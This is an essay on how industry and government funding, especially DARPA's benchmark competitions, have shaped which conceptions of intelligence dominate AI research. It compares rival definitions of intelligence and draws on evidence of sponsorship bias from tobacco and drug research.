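# How industry funding shapes which conceptions of intelligence dominate AI research

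## Competing conceptions of intelligence and what funding could change

Industry funding of AI research includes grants, salaries, computing power, data, access to models and sponsorship. Companies now supply much of what AI researchers need. Because researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, companies that fund research may help one conception of it spread at the expense of others, perhaps without meaning to. Finding out whether this happens requires knowing what the rival conceptions are and what it would mean for one to dominate.

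Researchers have disagreed about what intelligence is since the field began. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a workshop held in 1956. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the proposal was written to secure money and did not try to define intelligence. Nguyen, who works at the AI company Google DeepMind, traces many present disputes to that missing definition. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that large language models (networks trained on huge amounts of text) are intelligent and understand language. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has ranked current systems below a house cat in intelligence. They are judging much the same systems, but LeCun is thinking of planning and a grasp of the physical world, while Hinton is impressed by what the models can do with language.

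### The main conceptions

In AI's early decades, many researchers took intelligence to be reasoning over symbols. The classic statement of this view is Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). It describes a "physical symbol system", a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), joins them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The machine can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the machine can carry out. Newell and Simon hypothesised that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system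 (necessary), and that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence (sufficient).

Strictly, this is a claim about what produces intelligence. Newell and Simon measure intelligence by how well a system achieves stated ends despite variation and difficulty, a criterion that makes no reference to symbols.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned a criterion of this sort into mathematics. They worked from dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is:

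Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

π is the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on the history of the interaction. μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate, and the sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

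The weights put Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, into the definition. One odd result is that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low Υ despite earning a high reward at chess, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the tie between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The definition is also hard to apply, because no program can compute K exactly and the ranking of agents can change with the reference computer used to measure program length. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore offered a workable approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and conceded that building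 a test from the definition is not straightforward.

Chollet's complaint was that scores on tasks reveal little about intelligence unless one also knows what went into them. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues, engineers can "buy" as much skill as they like. Intelligence on this account is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet's full formula is long, but each task contributes roughly this:

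skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

In Chollet's measure, skill is the level of performance reached, weighted by how much the task matters. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that could not be derived from the system's starting state combined with the simplest program that did perfectly in training. If that program also handles the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it began to learn. Experience is the relevant new information it took in while learning. If two systems take the same course and one needs ten steps to learn what the other learns in a hundred, the measure counts only the steps each system needed.

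These quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so in practice researchers test for them indirectly. Chollet built a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), meant to require only knowledge that people seem to have from birth, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared. A later version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment and compares the number of moves it needs to solve the environment with a human baseline. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. That figure comes from an analysis of cost, however, while Chollet's own formula counts only information and leaves computation as an optional addition.

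A different approach is to model the definition of intelligence on the human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and on-the-spot reasoning, counts for 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scored 27% and its GPT-5 of 2025 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things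 and retain them.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are one choice among many and that a total score can hide a crippling gap. Legg and Hutter had raised a deeper objection long before. They pointed out that tests designed for people assume the test-taker is not a bundle of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions, which is safe to assume of a human but not of a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues try to address this by specifying tasks instead of fixed question sets, so that assessors can rephrase the questions. This should catch memorised answers, but perhaps not a large enough collection of tricks.

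Economic definitions are based on the work a system can do, without reference to the mind. OpenAI's, for instance, requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep economic measures separate from general intelligence because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. That example counts against any measure based on revenue, but less against one based on work, since no phone does most people's jobs.

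The accounts furthest from all of these come from robotics and parts of psychology. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) starts from robots such as Shakey, built in the late 1960s, which sensed a room, constructed a model of it, planned inside the model and only then moved. These robots were very slow, even in static rooms that engineers had prepared for them. Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that intelligence arises from a body's continuous interaction with a changing world rather than from a central reasoner, and that part of it lies in the sensors and in the physical coupling between robot and surroundings. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots built on this plan, which ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. They were made of parallel components that each linked perception directly to action. Brooks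 chose to define intelligence only loosely, as the sort of thing that humans do nearly all the time.

Social accounts define intelligence partly in relation to other people. The psychologist Anne Anastasi defined it as the combination of abilities that someone needs to survive and advance within a particular culture. Legg and Hutter, who quote this definition, see no conflict with their own view, because culture is part of the agent's environment. However, Anastasi's definition makes culture the basis for deciding which abilities matter, whereas Υ uses the length of a computer program. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) class intelligence with health and open-mindedness as a "thick" concept, one used to describe and praise at once, so deciding which abilities count as intelligence is also a value judgement. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence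 test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties, and that purpose helped determine what the test measured.

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical AI system with no body has trained on an enormous store of text, images and recorded games. It scores highly on hundreds of tasks, but it needs tens of thousands of attempts to learn a game unlike any in its training, where a person needs a few dozen. Real systems may learn faster or slower, but whether this one counts as intelligent depends on the conception of intelligence used.

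| Conception | Test | Is the example system intelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over symbols | Does it build, designate and interpret symbol structures in pursuit of its ends? | Unknown until someone examines its insides |
| Success across environments | How much reward does it collect over all computable environments, with simple ones weighted most? | To a degree; slow learning costs it reward |
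| Efficiency at learning new skills | How much new skill does it gain per unit of prior knowledge and experience? | Barely |
| Profile of human abilities | Does it match a well-educated adult in each of ten abilities? | In part, with a gap where new learning belongs |
| Economically valuable work | Does it outperform people at most paid work? | Possibly yes |
| Embodied | Does it cope, in real time, with a changing physical world? | No |
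| Social | Does it have the abilities that a given culture requires of its members? | No answer until someone names the culture and the role |

On the measure of success across environments, the system's vast training does not count against it, because the formula has no term for how an agent came to be. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that computational efficiency is not part of intelligence. They remark that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Slow learning can lower an agent's score, though, since the agent may miss reward while it works out an environment. The hundreds of tasks on which the system excels raise its score less than one would expect, because most tasks that people care about are complicated to describe, as chess is, and so get little weight in the formula.

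Chollet's formula for intelligence has both priors and experience in the denominator, so training counts against a system however one defines the system. What the model absorbed in training counts as priors if the system is the trained model, and as experience if the system is the untrained network together with its learning procedure.

Suppose engineers examined the system and found nothing in it that corresponded to symbols. Someone who treats symbolic reasoning as the mark of intelligence would have to call the system unintelligent. Newell and Simon could instead have treated its great general ability as evidence against their hypothesis, which they put forward as an empirical claim that could be false.

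In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a similar exercise on the real claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a performance-based definition supported the claim. The psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions did not, and the economic one gave no result without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but the pattern matches the table. A research field that rewards high scores across many tasks would favour some conceptions of intelligence even if nobody in it had argued for them.

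### Conception, method and goal

Debates about money in AI tend to confuse conceptions of intelligence, methods and goals. A conception is a view of what intelligence is. A method is a way of building AI, such as deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn patterns from large amounts of data, or scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, data and computation. A goal is what the field tries to achieve, and the best-known example is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

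Conceptions of intelligence, research methods and the goal of AGI can vary independently. Legg and Hutter's definition places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so a neural network, a logic program or a human being could in principle score a high Υ. A researcher who shares Chollet's view of intelligence may well use deep learning to pursue it. A researcher can also reject the goal of AGI while holding firm views on intelligence, or accept the goal without having any. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should drop AGI as its overriding aim, partly because people who profess that aim mean different things by it.

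Yet methods do seem to influence conceptions of intelligence. Brooks makes the most detailed case for this. The computers of the 1940s and 1950s had one fast processor connected by a narrow channel to a large, passive memory, an arrangement quite unlike a brain. Alan Turing had considered machines that could move and had cameras and microphones, but he set them aside as technically out of reach and recommended games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Searching through possible chess moves became a standard technique. Brooks argues that later researchers forgot this had been a concession to the equipment and took it for a principle about thought. If he is right, whoever supplies the machines can shape how researchers conceive of intelligence without holding any view of it themselves. But Brooks was arguing for a rival programme, and he offers a history without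 measuring what researchers believed, so his case is only suggestive.

Chollet gives a similar account of a later period. Deep learning had become a near-monopoly in AI by the late 2010s, and in Chollet's view it brought with it a picture of the mind as a blank network that gets all its skills from training data. Chollet offers no survey or count to connect the method's dominance to this conception of the mind.

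The same difficulty affects most of the evidence on funding. Bibliometric studies, which analyse publications in bulk, can identify a paper's techniques, topics, funders and authors' employers, but they rarely reveal what the authors take intelligence to be. A paper on training a neural network to find tumours in scans, for example, counts as deep learning research whether its authors believe that intelligence requires a body, think the word is useless or have never considered the question. If deep learning's share of publications doubles, researchers may have changed their minds about intelligence or may only have changed their tools. Inferring conceptions of intelligence from such figures therefore requires further evidence, such as what researchers say when asked or which results they accept as progress towards intelligence.

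Authors' employers are also a poor guide. Chollet was at Google when he published his criticism of judging AI by its skill at tasks, so a study that sorts papers by affiliation would attribute that criticism to industry. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency funded both Brooks and the team of Newell and Simon, despite their opposing views of intelligence, and Brooks also had money from Hughes, Siemens and Mazda. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount that industry once funded expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, while researchers neglected deep learning for decades. Companies do not appear to have a lasting preference for any one conception of intelligence. They may favour whatever they can build, measure and sell at the time, which at present would mean conceptions based on task performance and economically valuable work. Testing this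 hypothesis requires other evidence.

### What "dominate" could mean

A conception of intelligence might dominate AI research in at least four senses: it might underlie the largest share of papers, underlie the most cited papers, attract the most money, or be what most researchers believe. These senses can diverge. The most cited papers could be a small and unrepresentative set. One company's spending on a single large model could exceed the budgets of every laboratory that studies embodied intelligence, yet produce no publication. If nine papers in ten reported scores on standard tests while most of their authors privately doubted that the scores measure intelligence, the performance view would dominate the literature without having persuaded the field. A claim that industry has made one conception dominant is hard to assess unless it specifies which sense is meant, because funding could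 easily change the literature and the budgets without changing beliefs.

Company funding could influence which conceptions of intelligence dominate in several ways. Companies can give grants to scientists whose approach already suits them, without asking anyone to alter a result. Control over compute, the computing power available for training, running and studying models, affects which ideas anyone can test at full scale. Hiring draws researchers away from universities, including supervisors who might have taught students another view, and an employer's publication rules determine which findings outsiders can read. Benchmarks, shared sets of tasks with a scoring rule, turn a judgement about which abilities count into a score that others try to improve. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe how a benchmark and the kinds of model that do well on it can entrench each other. A company can also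 publish its own definition of AGI, which journalists, investors and legislators may adopt because they lack another.

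## How government funders made benchmark scores the measure of progress

Long before technology companies supplied most of the money for AI research, its main funder was the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at first called ARPA). It held that role for about three decades, and in the 1980s it began to award grants based on numerical scores. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct this history from 45 interviews, archives and a computational analysis of 90,000 papers. They argue that AI research has become a "monoculture", with one approach (ever-larger deep learning models) and one standard of success (accuracy of prediction), and that DARPA's change of policy laid the groundwork for it.

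### Grants without scores

J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's computing work from 1962 to 1964, preferred to fund people rather than projects. In 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million (over $20 million in 2023 dollars), and much of it went to Marvin Minsky. The agency then gave leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon grants of $2 million to $3 million a year, with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, recalled that grantees met to help the agency plan its next projects. When researchers had to show military relevance in the early 1970s, DARPA staff wrote the justifications, which the researchers never saw.

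Under this arrangement, grantees could hold different theories of thinking. Newell and Simon modelled how people solve problems, John McCarthy favoured formal logic, and Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules acting on one another. They had no agreed way to judge between these theories, because some valued likeness to the mind or brain and others valued mathematical rigour. Their computers were also too weak for realistic problems, so they demonstrated their ideas on "toy" ones such as stacking virtual blocks. A project succeeded if its machine did something no machine had done before. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The senior researchers among them remembered the period as one of "patient money".

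This arrangement had faults. Feigenbaum also said that ARPA had an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of a few senior figures were in. Minsky and Seymour Papert attacked Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks at Cornell, in a scathing 1969 book, and interest in such networks stayed low until the 1980s. DARPA's managers were poorly placed to correct this. An agency-commissioned history quoted by Koch and Peterson describes managers in the 1980s who lacked the expertise to assess the work and watched speakers for signs of nervousness, because grantees kept a "code of silence" about one another's failings.

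AI funding ran out in the late 1980s. Companies had sold expert systems for problems as hard as medical diagnosis, but specialists had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand, and the programs failed badly on anything the specialists had left out. Start-ups closed, and DARPA stopped giving grants without conditions.

### The common task method

DARPA's new approach began with speech recognition, a subject with a poor reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition in which the agency would choose the task, the data and the measure of success. Teams would test their systems on recordings they had never encountered, and the team that transcribed the most words correctly would win the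 grant. All teams had to share their methods. DARPA named this the Common Task Framework, though most researchers came to call it benchmarking.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics to estimate the most likely words in a stretch of speech. The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering" despite years of argument.

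The scores also helped officials who could not follow the research. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the tests as a neutral party, so DARPA no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress. One complaint at the time was that being tested felt like being back in first grade. Yet some laboratories took part without DARPA money, and researchers were soon testing their own systems every hour.

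A company laboratory, Bell Labs, supplied an early benchmark two decades before DARPA did. In the early 1960s, two of its researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people, and Highleyman later offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. They used the characters to test a method that its inventors had reported as 78.4% accurate. It reached 19.6% on the shared data, but nobody's grant depended on the result.

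Accounts differ on when scores became a general condition of funding. One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed credited Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, with demanding metrics every year, while others named Wayne and Sears. Both accounts could be right if the practice began in speech recognition and took fifteen years to reach most language research.

### From a funder's number to a dominant method

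In Koch and Peterson's account, the process starts with a funder who cannot judge between theories and needs a number to compare them. For speech recognition, that number was the share of words transcribed correctly, although everyone knew it ignored meaning and grammar. Choosing this measure also defined AI, for the purposes of the grant, as writing algorithms that did better on tasks of military or commercial use. Applicants no longer needed a theory of intelligence, and having a good one would not help them win the grant.

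Benchmark competitions then spread to computer vision and information retrieval, often without DARPA's involvement, and researchers kept public leaderboards of the best scores. Eventually a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning venues. Language researchers similarly told Gururaja and colleagues that a higher benchmark score was the only kind of result reviewers accepted without further justification. Both studies rely on what researchers remember and believe about reviewing, and neither compares accepted papers with rejected ones.

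Even so, several methods flourished side by side for about 25 years. Decision trees reach their answers through steps that a person can follow. Support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the widest gap between them, came with mathematical guarantees. With the limited data and computers of the time, these methods all achieved reasonably competitive scores, and reviewers still cared about qualities other than scores. In an influential 1984 theory, Leslie Valiant called for algorithms that were efficient with data and computation as well as accurate. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, showing how much a system learns from a little data.

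Tables that list only a system's final accuracy have since largely replaced learning curves, which show how efficiently it acquires a skill. That efficiency is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. Researchers who stopped drawing the curves therefore stopped routinely measuring one thing that intelligence might be, whatever their own views of it.

The balance between methods ended in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to recognise objects in photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Its error was more than 10% lower than that of any competitor. Its design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but AlexNet had 60 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. Graphics cards, made for video games, had made it practical to train a network that large. Other methods gained much less from graphics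 cards and large datasets. Once researchers knew that a bigger network with more data would score higher, the safest way to publish was to build a larger version of the leading method. Researchers whose methods were easier to explain or had a better theory behind them now had to justify lower scores.

Companies also displaced the government as the main outside force in this period. They had begun sponsoring contests earlier. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations, and more than 50,000 people took part. According to Orr and Kang, Netflix never used the winning entry, a combination of 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Companies spent far more after 2012. Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at over $6 billion, against at least $20 billion from Google, Microsoft and Meta.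 A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees at least some improvement, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

Control over the tests is concentrated too. In a 2022 interview with AIhub, Koch said that about 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that account for at least half of dataset use in machine learning. These institutions include elite universities as well as companies, so the figure does not measure corporate control alone.

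### How strong is the evidence of displacement?

For their quantitative test, Koch and Peterson searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels of papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords tied to five approaches. They then used a statistical model to estimate how fast papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed. The rate for deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

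Koch and Peterson count this as displacement because the field as a whole was growing exponentially. If researchers publish 500 papers a year on some method while the field grows from 5,000 papers a year to 20,000, the method's share falls from 10% to 2.5% although nobody has abandoned it. The method has lost standing, but that is consistent with newcomers choosing deep learning while everyone else carried on as before. The term "crowding out" suggests that researchers gave up on the alternatives, which a falling share does not establish.

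The data have other limits. They start six years after DARPA's first contest, so they don't cover what researchers worked on before benchmarks. None of the 14 venues is a robotics conference, where more researchers would hold that intelligence requires a body. The keywords identify methods, so the figures are weak evidence of what researchers thought intelligence was. Measuring topic diversity tests more directly for narrowing.

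Timing is perhaps the strongest evidence against the idea that benchmarks alone narrowed AI research. Researchers competed on scores for a quarter of a century while using many different methods, and the field narrowed only when large datasets and cheap parallel processors arrived. Koch and Peterson give weight to both causes, and the abstract of a later version of their paper, retitled *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, gives the combination more prominence. In the 2024 abstract, they credited an intervention by the US government with turning the field towards military and commercial tasks. In the later one, they do not mention the government. They describe a "symbiosis" in which deep learning excelled at the accuracy that benchmarks measured, while the opacity of its models made it harder for reviewers to judge the work in any other way. They are also more pessimistic in the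 later abstract, warning that formal scoring could narrow other creative fields, whereas in 2024 they stressed that AI's success challenged the belief that science needs free exploration. The new emphasis seems to fit the publication data better.

In either version, AI researchers already depended on a few patrons in the 1960s and had largely stopped trying to settle what intelligence is by the 1990s, before technology companies dominated the field. Critics often blame the companies for both. The earlier history does not rule out the companies' influence, since they inherited a system in which money could buy higher scores and higher scores led to publications, and they had more money than anyone else.

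### What the Defense Department asks for now

The government continued to shape research after companies could outspend it. Carnegie Mellon still gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). The researchers collected 7,187 documents inviting research proposals, which the department's agencies issued between 2007 and 2023. They used search tools and statistical sorting to choose which to read closely, including documents from three long-running programmes of "basic research", meaning research with no specific application in mind.

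Even these programmes steer research. One fellowship asks for "blue sky" ideas but requires them to relate to long-term national security needs. Many calls for proposals follow a pattern that Widder and colleagues name "one small problem", in which the funder praises a technique, notes that it fails under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix the failure in a military setting. The favoured technique changes over the years. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course, was prominent in the late 2000s, the study of networks took over around 2012, and AI came later. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic was about helping soldiers cope with stress and recover from brain injuries, but in later years it was mostly about finding ideas for AI.

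Government funders have not always shared companies' preferences. In 2017 and 2018, while Google and Facebook were investing heavily in deep learning, some government funding calls cited its "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. A 2019 call contrasted the efficient learning of octopuses with "brute force" machine learning, a contrast similar to Chollet's criticism. DARPA asked in 2010 for cameras that could combine learned patterns with symbolic knowledge, and in 2022 for machines that learn symbolic representations from a human partner. Work based on conceptions of intelligence that do poorly in accuracy tables could still get military funding.

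Widder and colleagues call their findings indicative and did not set out to measure how common each pattern is. A call for proposals shows what an agency hoped to buy, which may not be what it funded or what researchers then did. Universities also influenced the agencies, since techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after they became fashionable in universities.

### What a benchmark score can establish

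Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), defends benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He grants nearly everything their critics say, including that they serve industry's aims and give big laboratories an advantage, but argues that they worked and that researchers can partly explain why. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the ranking of models carries over surprisingly well. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but was otherwise made as different as possible. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. If a benchmark reliably identifies the better method, it can guide a field even when its scores don't predict accuracy on other datasets.

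Some of the researchers who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues credited benchmarks with bringing people together to exchange ideas and with moving the field on from techniques that appealed because they were elegant. The Bell Labs check of the 78.4% claim illustrates what researchers lose without a shared test.

How far can anyone reason from a score? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, answer with tools from the theory of psychological testing. A benchmark yields a model's average error on the test examples:

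R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of test examples, xᵢ is an input such as a photograph, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for how far the model's answer is from the label. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a model that mislabels 13 of 10,000 handwritten digits has an error of 0.0013. Researchers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over the whole population the test examples came from. The measured error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test examples are independent of the model (nobody trained the model on them, for instance), are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

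These conditions support a claim about more digits or photographs of the same kind. Researchers need further assumptions, and evidence for each, to conclude that a model classifies other sets of photographs well or that the field has made progress on image classification in general. A conclusion about intelligence requires at least one more assumption, that the task captures what intelligence is, which proponents of the rival conceptions dispute.

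Large language models make even the basic conditions for benchmarking hard to meet. Companies train them on vast amounts of web text, which may include the test questions or similar ones, so a weaker model can outscore a stronger one because its training data was closer to the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. A harder problem to fix is that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones. The stable rankings central to Hardt's defence of benchmarks come mainly from the ImageNet years.

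### Critiques from 2025 and 2026

Recent critics disagree about what should replace current benchmarking practice. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) calls for a unified, quality-controlled testing system and asks why AI evaluation should be less careful than school exams. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) reject the tables of scores themselves, which they consider irrelevant to knowledge about language and harmful to society and the environment.

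In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) worry that benchmarking leads researchers to neglect ideas that score badly now but would prove valuable later, though they do not consider benchmarking itself a mistake. Their best example is neural networks, which lost ground in the late 1990s when support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day. Some of the language researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues likewise blamed score-driven funding for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Benchmarks favour whichever methods score best with the computers and data available at the time, so they have no fixed bias towards deep learning.

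The example of neural networks is better evidence that a focus on benchmarks can delay good ideas than that it can permanently eliminate them, since neural networks survived and eventually proved their worth on benchmarks. Ideas that were abandoned for lack of a good score are much harder to find, so nobody knows how many there were. Lotfi and colleagues add that the problem grows when researchers ask whether a system is safe or aligned, because they must first work out what would count as success.

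Among critiques of benchmarks, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) bears most directly on company influence. It examines the benchmarks that model builders choose to highlight. Many of the papers behind these benchmarks pay little attention to whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, and present results as signs of progress towards AGI. The benchmarks are presented as broad tests of knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. The paper concludes that highlighted benchmarks serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation, though this may not hold for the thousands that companies never advertise. DARPA originally adopted scores on narrow tasks because it had lost patience with grand claims about general intelligence, but companies now cite such scores to support similar claims.

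## What tobacco and drug research show about sponsorship bias

Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have measured whether a study's funding source predicts its conclusions, an association they call a funding effect. No one has studied this as extensively in AI research, so critics of company influence often draw on evidence from medicine, especially the history of tobacco. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on whether it concerns biased results or a biased choice of questions.

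### Bias in results

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking does no harm, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39. Barnes and Bero tested whether a review's quality, topic, year or peer-review status could explain the pattern, but only the authors' industry ties predicted a finding of no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

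The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* wrongly took this to mean that a review by authors with industry ties was 88 times more likely to find no harm. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and they grow much faster than the chance itself. Authors without industry ties wrote 10 of the reviews that found no harm and at most 77 reviews in total, so at least 13% of their reviews found no harm. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, the rate among authors with ties was less than eight times as high. An eightfold gap would still be enormous. The BMJ also reported that three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them.

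The effect is smaller in drug research, but there is far more evidence for it. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

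Sloppy methods do not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. *Industry funding by itself is not a reason for rating down studies* argues on similar grounds that reviewers should not treat a trial as being at high risk of bias merely because a company paid for it. It cites a survey of trials in three major journals, in which company-funded trials were more often blinded and more likely to post their results in a public registry. They also had smaller samples, and they more often compared the drug with a placebo and measured a stand-in for the outcome that patients care about.

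*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that psychiatric drugs looked 49% more effective in trials involving their makers than when the same drugs were tested against the same competitors without their makers' involvement. Because the study compared trials of the same drugs, it could separate the effect of funding from the possibility that companies pay for trials of drugs that are better. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with a rival's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

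Most of this gap seems to come from unpublished trials. Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, but only 23% had results in the data. If only one in four of the trials that were run appears in the data, adding the missing ones would shrink the effect by about 90%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the missing trials resembled the few unpublished ones Oostrom could find. Still, it suggests that a literature can mislead readers even when each published trial is sound. Oostrom also found that the innocent explanation is partly true. Companies do test more effective drugs, and they also choose weaker ones for comparison.

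### Bias in the choice of questions

A sponsor can also affect research by choosing which questions to fund. The evidence as a whole can then be lopsided even if every resulting study is accurate. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* compares sponsorship to a megaphone that amplifies the interests that happen to match the sponsor's.

In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how companies influence research agendas, covering industries from tobacco and alcohol to mining. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises their findings. Nineteen studies showed that companies favour research on things they can sell. Drug and device makers fund research on drugs and devices, while food companies fund more research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than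 on diets. Seven studies used internal company documents, which showed that firms set research agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits. In the other ten, researchers described their experience. Those with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses, and researchers' views on whether this was acceptable tended to depend on whether they took such funding.

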